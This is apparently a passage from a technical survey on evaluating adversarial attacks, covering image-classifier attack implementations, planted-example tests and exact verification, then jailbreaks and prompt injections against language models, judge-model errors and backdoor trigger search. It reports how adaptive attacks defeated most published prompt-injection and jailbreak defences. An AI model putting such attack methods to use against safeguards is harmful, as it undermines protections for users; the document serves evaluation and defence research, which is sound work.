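Different implementations of the same attack often performed very differently. For APGD, the average AOIs include these:

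| Norm and data | Stronger implementation | Weaker implementation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) |
| ℓ∞, ImageNet | 97% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) |

Cinà and colleagues trace the first gap to a default setting. ART starts APGD from five random points, while the original code uses one. If a run from one starting point takes 200 queries, 2,000 queries are enough to test ten budgets with one start each, but only two budgets with five starts each. The ART version therefore ran out of queries before it could try small budgets. It might do much better with more queries, so the low score does not prove that the code is wrong.

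On ImageNet, the original code used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio loss. This may explain the gap, but the two implementations performed similarly on CIFAR-10 under both norms, so the effect of the loss appears to depend on the model or the data.

Other problems were programming errors. The DeepFool attack in TorchAttacks could crash on images with a particular label, and Foolbox's version of the ℓ0 FMN attack could crash during its projection step. One attack in Foolbox succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on the distance. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to check an attack's code before relying on it. A quick way to start is to run two implementations with the same settings on a few dozen images.

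### Combining attacks under a query limit

Running a whole pool on every model takes a lot of computation. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested whether a small ensemble could nearly match the pool's results. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, which solve the min-radius form. They also ran these attacks from random starting points and aimed them at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

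They built the ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on another 13, with 1,000 images per model. A greedy algorithm repeatedly gave more queries to whichever run raised the average AOI most per extra query, stopping at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Some runs received only 100 or 200 queries because longer runs rarely found smaller distances. For a fixed amount of computation, several short runs of different attacks can therefore be more useful than one long run.

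The next table gives the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The first two columns of results compare AOI over the whole curve. The last two compare robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budgets, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual budget, 4,000 queries | Usual budget, 12,000 queries |
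|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The evidence is strongest under ℓ2. With 12,000 queries, the ensemble gave robust accuracies at the usual budget that were on average 1.5 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack gave 20.3% and the ensemble 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated robustness by at least 4.8 points. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points on average, so an evaluator who only needs robust accuracy at 8/255 has little reason to replace AutoAttack with this ensemble.

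The whole-curve comparison is less direct because AutoAttack does not return minimum distances. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and interpolated linearly between the results. Many AOIs differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the interpolation could affect some of the counts.

The attacks also differ in how many queries they use. The ensembles have a fixed query allowance, whereas AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds. Under ℓ2, AutoAttack averaged between 372 and 7,006 queries per image, depending on the held-out model. The 4,000-query ensemble therefore used fewer queries than AutoAttack on the most robust models but more on the weakest.

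The ensembles are nested, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and add more later. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 queries is below an established model's curve after 12,000. More queries can't raise the new model's curve, but the established model's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness. A stronger attack might lower it below the new model's, so the early result does not prove which model is more robust.

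### When every attack in the pool fails

A pool's best result is not necessarily the true optimum. Suppose every image has a robustness radius of 0.01, but every attack in the pool returns 0.05. Every attack will then have an AOI of 100%, although the distances are five times too large. This can happen when all the attacks depend on the same misleading gradients. Scionis and colleagues include only gradient attacks in their pool, and they acknowledge that it does not reliably evaluate defences that mask their gradients.

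Adding attacks that search in different ways reduces this risk. In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues compared perturbations by the ratio of their ℓ1 norm to their ℓ2 norm. If a perturbation changes only k pixel values, all by the same amount, this ratio is √k. For a CIFAR-10 image, it ranges from 1 when one value changes to about 55 when all 3,072 values change equally.

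On 500 ImageNet-100 images, the ratio depended on the norm, the loss and the solver. PyGRANSO's perturbations varied more than those of APGD or FAB. Liang and colleagues see this variety as a reason to combine solvers. However, for the max-loss form, they measured it on a model without adversarial training, which they chose so that every attack would succeed. Their measurements show that the attacks find different adversarial examples, but not that this variety leads to more successes on a robust model.

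### Planting an adversarial example

Evaluators can also test the attack on a problem known to have a solution. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) modify the defended model so that every tested image has an adversarial example within the budget. If the original attack often fails on the modified model, its failures on the unmodified model are weak evidence of robustness.

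For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random images around the original. Some lie well inside the budget, and others lie exactly on its edge.
2. Pass them all through the defended model, but stop before its last layer and keep the internal features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. It must put the original and the inner images in one class and the images on the edge in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
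4. Run the original attack on the modified model.

Every image on the edge is now an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and the model assigns it to a different class from the original. The earlier layers stay the same, so any masking they cause should still hinder the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer's weights to keep the logits in their original range, since very large or small logits can make weak attacks fail.

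The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. A high score means little if the planted examples are easy to find by chance. If adversarial examples fill 1% of the allowed set, 200 random points from that set will include at least one about 87% of the time. The test therefore also measures the success rate of a random search that tries about as many points as the attack.

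Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, all for ℓ∞ budgets, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken most of these defences, so the most useful cases are the two that nobody had broken before:

- For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted example on only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let the model's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After fixing them and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75, Zimmermann and colleagues got a perfect score, and the real model's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
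- A defence by Yang and colleagues tries to detect and reject adversarial examples. Its original attack ignored the detector and scored only 0.26 on the standard version of the test. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Defences that use a detector need a second version of the test, because the detector may rarely reject anything on the modified problem, and an attack can then pass while ignoring the detector. In the second version, the attack must instead find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. An attack has to pass both versions. The original attack on the defence by Yang and colleagues scored 0.63 on the second.

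Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted class instead of its true class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this because the modified model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. For four defences, a stronger attack still failed the test even though it greatly reduced the real model's robust accuracy. A low score is therefore a reason to improve the attack, but it doesn't invalidate the adversarial examples the attack has already found.

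The evaluator can make the test harder by using more inner images or by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted examples. One defence had a robust accuracy of 32.32% under ordinary PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues moved the modified model's boundary closer to the planted examples, PGD and APGD succeeded less often, while FAB still succeeded every time. At a suitable difficulty, the test could therefore distinguish FAB, the strongest attack, from the other two.

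They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. Most attacks will eventually pass this way, so the comparison with random search matters more than the pass itself. If an attack succeeds on 98% of images, that is some evidence that it is effective when random search succeeds on 5%, but very little when random search succeeds on 90%.

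### Attacking at a rescaled radius

The distance found by one attack can provide a known answer for testing another. If a min-radius attack finds an adversarial example at distance r, at least one solution exists within a budget of 1.2r, so a max-loss attack with that budget should have a 100% success rate.

Liang and colleagues tried this with PyGRANSO on 60 CIFAR-10 images, using the ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 norms, for which they had no established attack to compare against. At 1.2r, no image should have survived, but 13% (about eight images) survived under ℓ1.5 and 1% (about one image) under ℓ8. The attack's failures on these images can't be evidence of robustness, because the solver had already found an adversarial example for each image in its earlier run.

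They also repeated the max-loss attack with a budget of 0.8r, which tests the radius instead. If r is the true radius, no adversarial example exists at 0.8r, so every image should survive. An adversarial example at that budget proves that r was at least 25% too large. This happened for one of the 60 images under ℓ1.5 (98.33% survived) and for four under ℓ8 (93.33% survived).

Survival at 0.8r does not prove that the radius is accurate. Under ℓ1.5, the same solver missed about one in eight solutions even with the larger budget of 1.2r, so it may also have missed some at 0.8r. Using a different attack for the second run would make the test more informative, because two different attacks are less likely to fail for the same reason.

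Evaluators can also compare radii across norms. The ℓ1.5 norm of any perturbation is at least as large as its ℓ2 norm, which is at least as large as its ℓ8 norm. The true radii must follow the same order, and Liang and colleagues found that their computed radii did. If an attack returns an ℓ2 radius of 1.2 and an ℓ1.5 radius of 1.1 for the same image, the ℓ2 search has missed a smaller perturbation. The evaluator can replace the ℓ2 result with the perturbation from the ℓ1.5 search, whose ℓ2 norm is at most 1.1.

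### Exact verification as a reference

A complete verifier can settle whether an image that survived an attack is robust, because it will eventually either prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget or find one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, does this.

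The program first computes an upper bound on the margin loss over all allowed changes. If this bound is negative, the image is robust. If the bound is positive, the program uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU unit being on or off, and computes a tighter bound for each. It keeps splitting the cases it can't settle. For smaller networks, it can also use mixed integer programming, which represents the on or off state of each unit as a variable that must be 0 or 1.

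Suppose the perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1, and the margin loss is r(δ) − 2r(δ − 0.5) − 0.6, where r is a ReLU unit. The true maximum is −0.1, at δ = 0.5, so the input is robust. Replacing each unit with the best straight-line bound gives an upper bound of 0.15 for the whole range, which is inconclusive. Now split the range at δ = 0, where the first unit switches on:

- For δ ≤ 0, both units are off and the margin loss is always −0.6.
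- For δ ≥ 0, the first unit simply outputs δ, so it no longer needs an approximation. The new upper bound is −0.1.

Both bounds are negative, which proves that no adversarial example exists.

A verifier may run out of time because there are so many cases to check. With 30 units that could each be on or off, there are up to about a billion combinations, although good bounds rule out most of them early. In the competition, the time limits for all the problems in one benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 images.

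Verifiers now attempt fairly large networks. The 2026 benchmarks include classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a vision transformer, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters in its standard form. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also includes CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and VGG-16 among the 2025 benchmarks. But verifiers cannot necessarily settle every image at the usual budgets, even for networks in the competition. Difficulty also depends on how many pixels can change, by how much, and how many units can switch on or off as a result.

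Some tools also give weaker guarantees than a proof. Kaulen and colleagues describe one that can use a statistical method on larger networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic, so such a result can't serve as an exact answer.

Even a claimed proof can be wrong if the software has a bug. The organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that claims to have found an adversarial example must produce it, and the organisers run the network on it to check. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one. An incorrect proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

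Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could correctly prove an image robust while another received credit for an adversarial example just outside the budget. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every input to satisfy its constraints exactly. To allow for rounding differences between programs, they still gave full points if the output missed its condition by at most 10⁻⁴, but such a result could not overturn another tool's proof.

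The competition ranks verifiers and does not measure how many adversarial examples an ordinary attack misses. An evaluator can estimate this by running a verifier on a random sample of the images that survive the attack. In the running example, 600 of the 1,000 images survive. Suppose the verifier examines 60 of them, proves 40 robust, finds adversarial examples for 8 and runs out of time on 12. The attack has missed adversarial examples for between 8 and 20 of the 60 images, or 13% to 33%. Applying this range to all 600 survivors gives a robust accuracy between 40% and 52%, before allowing for sampling error, compared with the 60% measured with the attack. More computing time could narrow the range by settling some of the 12 undecided images.

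## What changes when the attacked model is a language model

A language model continues a text, called a prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model comply anyway, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as an email. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or injected tasks on which the attack succeeds. A poor search for attacks lowers this rate and makes the model look safer than it is. The tests that can expose a poor search on images rely on very small changes to the input, which text does not allow.

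### Local optima in text

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) writes the attack as the usual loss-maximisation problem, but notes that solving it for discrete inputs requires a specialised algorithm. An attack can raise a pixel value by 0.001, but it can change a token only by replacing it with another. The KKT conditions and FOSC both rely on gradients, so neither is defined for a choice between tokens.

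The closest equivalent to a stationary point is a text that no single change improves. The search in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) stops when it reaches one. It tries three kinds of one-word change, and a version limited to one of these consistently succeeded less often. Whether a text is a local optimum therefore depends on which changes the search is allowed to make.

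Checking every change takes a lot of compute. With 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million single-token changes. If 1,000 of them would improve the objective and the attack tries 512 at random, it will miss all 1,000 about 60% of the time. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) makes the same point about a search that edits a set of texts. Finding no improvement shows that the result is a local optimum with respect to single edits only if the search has tried every one. Even then, it can miss an improvement that needs two changes at once, and 20 tokens allow about 475 billion two-token changes.

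### Solutions that correspond to no text

Attacks can recover a useful gradient through a continuous relaxation. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. A relaxed attack optimises these numbers directly, or fills each position with a mixture, such as 60% of one token and 40% of another. The KKT conditions apply again, but the solution may not correspond to any text.

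Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings 0, 1 and 3, and the attack succeeds if its objective, 1 − (e − 2)², exceeds 0.5. The relaxed attack, which can choose any value of e, finds the maximum at e = 2, where the objective is 1 and the slope is zero. Rounding to either nearest token restores feasibility but lowers the objective to 0, so the attack fails. No token succeeds here, so the relaxed result would make a robust model look vulnerable. With many token positions, however, some text far from the relaxed solution might still succeed, so failure after rounding is not evidence of robustness.

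*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that rounding effective embeddings to their nearest tokens made the attack stop working, as its loss jumped and stayed high. *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018) had already abandoned relaxation for a direct search over tokens, which started from ten random points and stopped after a full sweep without improvement.

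Another approach is to penalise mixtures of tokens until each position holds almost a single token. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does this to raise the scores given by models that grade reasoning steps. One model's average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954 when the attack added 100 tokens, but another's fell from 0.658 to 0.437. Any added tokens may lower that second model's score, or the search may have missed better ones, and the averages aren't enough to tell which.

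A sequence of real tokens can still be infeasible if no user could enter it, for example because it contains control tokens that only the chat software may insert. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that two widely used attack tools often fail to exclude such sequences. Counting them as successful attacks makes a model look less robust, as counting over-budget images does. Beyer and colleagues recommend storing every candidate as a string that a user could submit. In their test, however, stricter filtering lowered the attack success rate only from 78% to 77%.

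### Attacks on problems that brute force had solved

The text attacks available in 2023 rarely succeeded against chat models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two of them, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a model whose training discouraged toxic language. Even when the attacker controlled 30 tokens, neither attack produced toxic output in more than 8% of cases, which could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

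To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems with known solutions. They did not need to plant adversarial examples, as Zimmermann and colleagues had done for images, because brute force could find inputs that worked. They used GPT-2, an older model without safety training, and built each test case as follows:

1. Take a short text from Wikipedia as the fixed end of the prompt.
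2. Put every possible token sequence of a given length in front of it, or a million random ones if there are too many, and record how GPT-2 continues.
3. Keep the texts that lead to only a few different continuations, and make the rarest continuation the target.
4. Run the attack, which passes if it finds any opening that produces the target.

For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama". If the text before it is "The first name [", a closing bracket becomes likely, so the bracket could serve as a target. The targets were harmless, and each appeared for about one sequence in a million. Carlini and colleagues averaged the pass rates over eight sets of cases and also gave the attacks more tokens than brute force had needed:

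| Tokens allowed, compared with brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

A perfect attack would score 100% throughout. ARCA missed a solution in almost nine cases out of ten, so its failures on Vicuna were very weak evidence of robustness. A fresh random search of a million sequences would have succeeded about 63% of the time, far more often than either attack, but it would have taken a lot of computation.

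Brute force takes so much computation that the test was limited to GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks that fail on GPT-2, which is easier to attack, are unlikely to succeed on aligned models. The test shows that the attacks were weak, but not that Vicuna was vulnerable. In separate experiments on models that accept images as well as text, PGD on the image produced toxic output every time with at most 500 steps, although the attack had no meaningful limit on how much it could change the image. Carlini and colleagues conjecture that better text attacks would also succeed.

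Researchers do not appear to have rerun this test with newer attacks, so there is no direct measurement of how much of the gap those attacks have closed. Other tests also use a known answer. *ToxScreen* (2026) examines models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour, and checks whether a search ranks the planted trigger above about 24,000 random tokens. Its criterion is stricter because only the planted trigger counts, whereas the GPT-2 test accepted any input that worked.

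### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Results on published defences support the 2023 conjecture. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically using fixed lists of known attack prompts or searches that used little computation. Attacks that were adapted to each defence and used much more computation succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

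For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. For two defences that reword or mark up the prompt, it rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard, a separate model that screens inputs, did better than the other detectors, but the attack still succeeded 71% of the time. Against MELON, the success rate was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it, so testing only the weaker attack would have overstated MELON's robustness by 19 percentage points.

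Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, which makes their figures unusually trustworthy as evidence that the defences failed. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each was tested on roughly its original benchmark. They also don't isolate the effect of a longer search, since the new attacks differed from the old ones in both method and computation.

Even these attacks missed some successes. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers in a competition with more than 500 participants collectively succeeded every time. The human figure pools many people's attempts, so it does not mean a single tester would beat the search.

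Adaptive attacks have not broken every defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the model's own text processing. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attack designed for a defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it, so the lower figure may mean the adaptation was weak. The paper tested one hand-written template and calls the contrast with other defences suggestive. In one of the three applications, the attack also failed every time without Progent, so the results there could not show whether Progent helped.

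### When a judge model decides what counts as success

An evaluator can verify an image attack by comparing the predicted class with the true one. Deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful is harder, and most evaluators leave it to a judge, usually another language model. If the judge flags a harmless answer, the evaluator counts a failed attack as a success, and the model looks less robust than it is. The measured success rate is then no longer a lower bound on the model's vulnerability.

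The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely it is to produce a false success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, its errors are independent, and the attack stops at the first flagged answer. If the model never gives a harmful answer, an attack that makes up to 1,000 attempts on a request still has a 63% chance of a false success. With up to 10,000 attempts, a false success is almost certain.

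*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) measured how often judges make such errors. The study ran five attacks on four models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. The labellers scored each answer from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. On a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, where guessing would have been right half the time, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58% on another's. For a second judge, the chance of scoring a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% across attacks on one model, so changing its threshold would not have made it reliable.

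These figures measure judges' accuracy only on answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. To save labelling effort, the study left out the rest, including plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But errors on flagged answers matter most, because those answers determine the reported success rate.

The study corrects each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that humans also consider harmful. For example, an attack with a measured rate of 90% and a precision of 30% would have a corrected rate of 27%, below the 42% of an attack with a measured rate of 60% and a precision of 70%. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and succeeds if any of them works. In the case the study plots, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards.

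The size of the correction is uncertain. The study counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, a precision of 22%, but its printed percentages put the harmful share at 78%. Each higher score from 1 to 5 was rarer than the one before, which fits the counts. The method can also correct too much. If 30% of flagged answers are harmful and errors are independent, five flagged answers to the same request include at least one real success 83% of the time. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

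Nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed as safe, so the correction can only lower success rates. But judges also miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different answer style could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24 on the same data. If the rate rose from 0.10 to 0.34, a true success rate of 50% would appear as 33% instead of 45%. A defence that only changes how a model writes could therefore seem to make the model safer.

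Adding more judges is not a dependable remedy. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Measurements that can replace a stationarity test

Even if we could prove that a text attack's objective had converged, the proof would have limited value, because many attacks only maximise the probability that the answer begins with a chosen phrase. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model can produce the phrase and then continue safely. In the March 2026 study, human ratings of the flagged answers showed no clear rise in harmfulness as the attacks progressed. It is more useful to measure the attack's success directly, and how it changes with effort.

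A curve of success rate against search budget shows whether the attack was still finding new successes when it stopped. A flat end is weak evidence of convergence, as with a loss curve, but a rising end shows that the search was too short. The curve also helps compare attacks fairly, which Beyer and colleagues say requires either equal budgets or equal success rates. With default settings, GCG, a common token-search attack, uses 256,000 forward passes per request, while PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite prompts, uses about 60,000. GCG can reach substantial success rates with far fewer steps, so comparing only the default runs makes it look less efficient than it is.

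For attacks that sample repeatedly, evaluators can estimate the success rate after many attempts without running them all. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this from a few attempts per request, giving each request its own success probability. The separate probabilities matter because the same average can produce different success rates. If every request had a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts would succeed on 63% of requests. If half had a 2% chance and the rest none, the average would still be 1%, but 100 attempts would succeed on only 43%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly finds that much of the risk in use comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities of harmful output, and studies how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Such forecasts assume that the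 attack keeps sampling in the same way, so they don't cover an attacker who finds a better method.

Sometimes the budget is too small for an adaptive attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) identifies the one defence it did not attack adaptively for this reason, so that readers don't mistake the result for robustness to adaptive attacks.

Repeated runs show how much of a result is due to chance. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked a judge for ten verdicts on each answer and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, but did not change the ranking of the attacks. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. Repeated verdicts can reveal a judge's random errors, but not an error it makes every time. This may be why the human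 labels in the March study changed a ranking and the repeated verdicts did not. Requiring unanimity is also strict, since an answer that the judge flags 95% of the time would count as a success only about 60% of the time.

Monteuuis and colleagues also repeated the attacks with different random seeds. Success rates usually varied by at most 20 percentage points, but in one configuration they varied by 50. The test set had only ten requests, so a single changed result moved the rate by ten points. They advise averaging over at least three seeds, but more seeds do not make up for too few requests. Even with 150 requests, Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%. They also found that GCG's success rate on one model ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of message formatting, token filtering and numerical precision.

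Human checks can correct for the judge's systematic errors. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. An evaluator can check both flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose an attack produces one answer to each of 1,000 requests and the judge flags 300. If people check 100 answers from each group and find that 70 of the flagged answers and 5 of the unflagged ones are harmful, the estimated number of real successes is 300 × 0.70 + 700 × 0.05 = 245, or 24.5%. The judge's flags alone give a success rate of 30%, and correcting only for false positives gives 21%.

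## Reporting attack convergence and reading such reports

Readers can judge a robustness figure only if they know how the attack that produced it ended. For image classifiers, many evaluators follow the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). It covers the whole evaluation, from the choice of threat model to the release of code, and several items concern convergence.

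### What the 2019 guidelines ask for

Evaluators should publish all the settings of an attack, explain how they chose them, and carry out these checks:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plot attack success against iterations until it levels off | A run that stopped while it was still finding adversarial examples | A search caught in a cycle or climbing a misleading loss |
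| Double the iterations and look for new successes | The same problem, across the whole test set | A search stuck in a flat region |
| Start from random points | Results that depend on the starting point | Adversarial examples that very few starting points lead to |
| Vary the step size and other settings | Steps that overshoot or barely move | A loss or attack that doesn't suit the defence |
| Raise the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero | An attack that fails where success is possible | Failures that occur only at small budgets |

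If an iterative attack does worse than a single-step one, Carlini and colleagues also suggest plotting the loss for a single image. The loss should improve at almost every step, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help. Plotting one image avoids averaging, which can hide unfinished runs.

According to "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel should converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations. Attacks without gradients often need more than 100,000 queries, and one published gradient attack needed a million iterations. Few realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000, so an attacker's limited compute is rarely a good reason to stop at 100.

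The guidelines recommend at least ten random starting points. Starting away from the original image can reduce the distance an attack needs by 10%, which is enough to change the result for images where that distance is close to the budget.

The curve of accuracy against perturbation budget also exposes impossible claims. In MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no model can have a median robustness radius above 9. But failure at huge budgets doesn't prove that a result at 8/255 is wrong, as the six robust models that failed the unbounded test showed.

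Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically. They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and they point out that some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training, do not. For example, a later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist item by item, but its entry on the threat model mostly lists features that the defence lacks, such as a detector, instead of what the attacker knows and can do. Its answers to three other items point to the same figure, which a reader still has to study to find out whether the attack converged.

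### What AutoAttack's warnings cover

Many evaluators now run AutoAttack instead of tuning attacks themselves. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) describes it as a response to the 2019 advice and credits it with "automatic convergence checks".

That description is misleading. According to the copy of AutoAttack's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, its developers added automatic checks in September 2021 to detect models for which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. For example, a model that answers randomly needs a separate version that averages gradients over several runs.

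APGD monitors its progress, which may be what Torp and colleagues had in mind, but only to decide when to shrink its steps. To find out whether a surviving image is at a stationary point, or whether a longer run would break it, an evaluator has to test that separately. Scionis and colleagues add that AutoAttack has no tool for checking how close its result is to the best that a wider set of attacks could find.

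AutoAttack can, however, help detect gradient masking. Its gradient-free attack, Square, runs after the three gradient attacks. Square uses less information about the model, so it should rarely succeed where they have failed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, flags results as potentially unreliable when Square lowers accuracy further than the gradient attacks did. Its maintainers also invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

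Torp and colleagues tested defences meant to stop an attacker from reconstructing training images, including one called NegLS. On a face-recognition network with this defence, APGD with cross-entropy left an accuracy of 78.2% at a budget of 0.031, while Square left 0.4%. An evaluator who had used only that version of APGD would have reported that the model was highly robust. But targeted APGD and FAB each reduced accuracy to zero, so adding Square could not lower it further. A flag based on all three gradient attacks would therefore not trigger, which is correct because a final accuracy of 0% cannot overstate robustness.

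The absence of a flag is weaker evidence when Square is a poor attack on the model, because all four of AutoAttack's attacks may then fail together without raising it. Carlini and colleagues name randomised models as the most common kind that defeats gradient-free attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable models that still mask their gradients, and warns that gradient-free attacks can also be weak against randomised ensembles of these models.

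### Convergence evidence in recent papers

A few papers from 2026 show how much the evidence can vary, though they are not a representative sample.

Torp and colleagues report the accuracy left by each of AutoAttack's four attacks at four perturbation budgets, using 1,024 images per model. At the usual budget of 0.031, the full ensemble reduced almost every model to 0%, so convergence matters only at the smaller budgets, where models still classify many images correctly. On an undefended network at a budget of 0.0005, the three gradient attacks left accuracy between 89.9% and 90.0%, and Square left 95.5%. The gradient attacks were expected to be stronger than Square, and their close agreement is moderately good evidence that none of them stopped much too early.

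*Geometry Is Not Robustness* relies on a flattened loss curve as evidence of convergence. Scionis and colleagues report results at three query budgets, so a reader can see how much a longer search improves the estimate.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, give unusually detailed evidence for a CIFAR-10 model that starts each classification from a random internal state. They ran PGD with five restarts and averaged gradients over five runs of the model at each step. Accuracy without an attack was 86.81%, and it fell as follows:

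| Perturbation budget | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.80% | 77.90% | 76.51% | 76.10% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 82.32% | 82.28% | 82.26% | 82.11% |

Habibi and colleagues interpret the steady fall as a sign that the gradients are informative. The curve does show that extra steps help, but under the 2019 guidelines an attack has not converged if doubling its steps still improves it. Here the last doubling lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by only 0.41 points, so running the same attack for longer would probably change little.

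A transfer attack revealed a much larger problem. Habibi and colleagues created adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on their model, which reduced its accuracy to 70.59%. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models had reduced it only to 76.63%, averaged over five trained models. An attack with full access to the model should do better than one that has never used it, so the gradient attacks must have missed many adversarial examples. AutoAttack was stronger than the transfer attack on a simpler version of the model without the new pretraining, reducing accuracy to 64.98% compared with 67.05%.

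They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might lower the result further, but their headline figure is still 76.63%, which is 5.34 points above the 71.29% for the best earlier randomised defence in their comparison. The transfer result is slightly below 71.29%, but this doesn't show which model is more robust, because the earlier defence was tested with AutoAttack and not with the same transfer attack.

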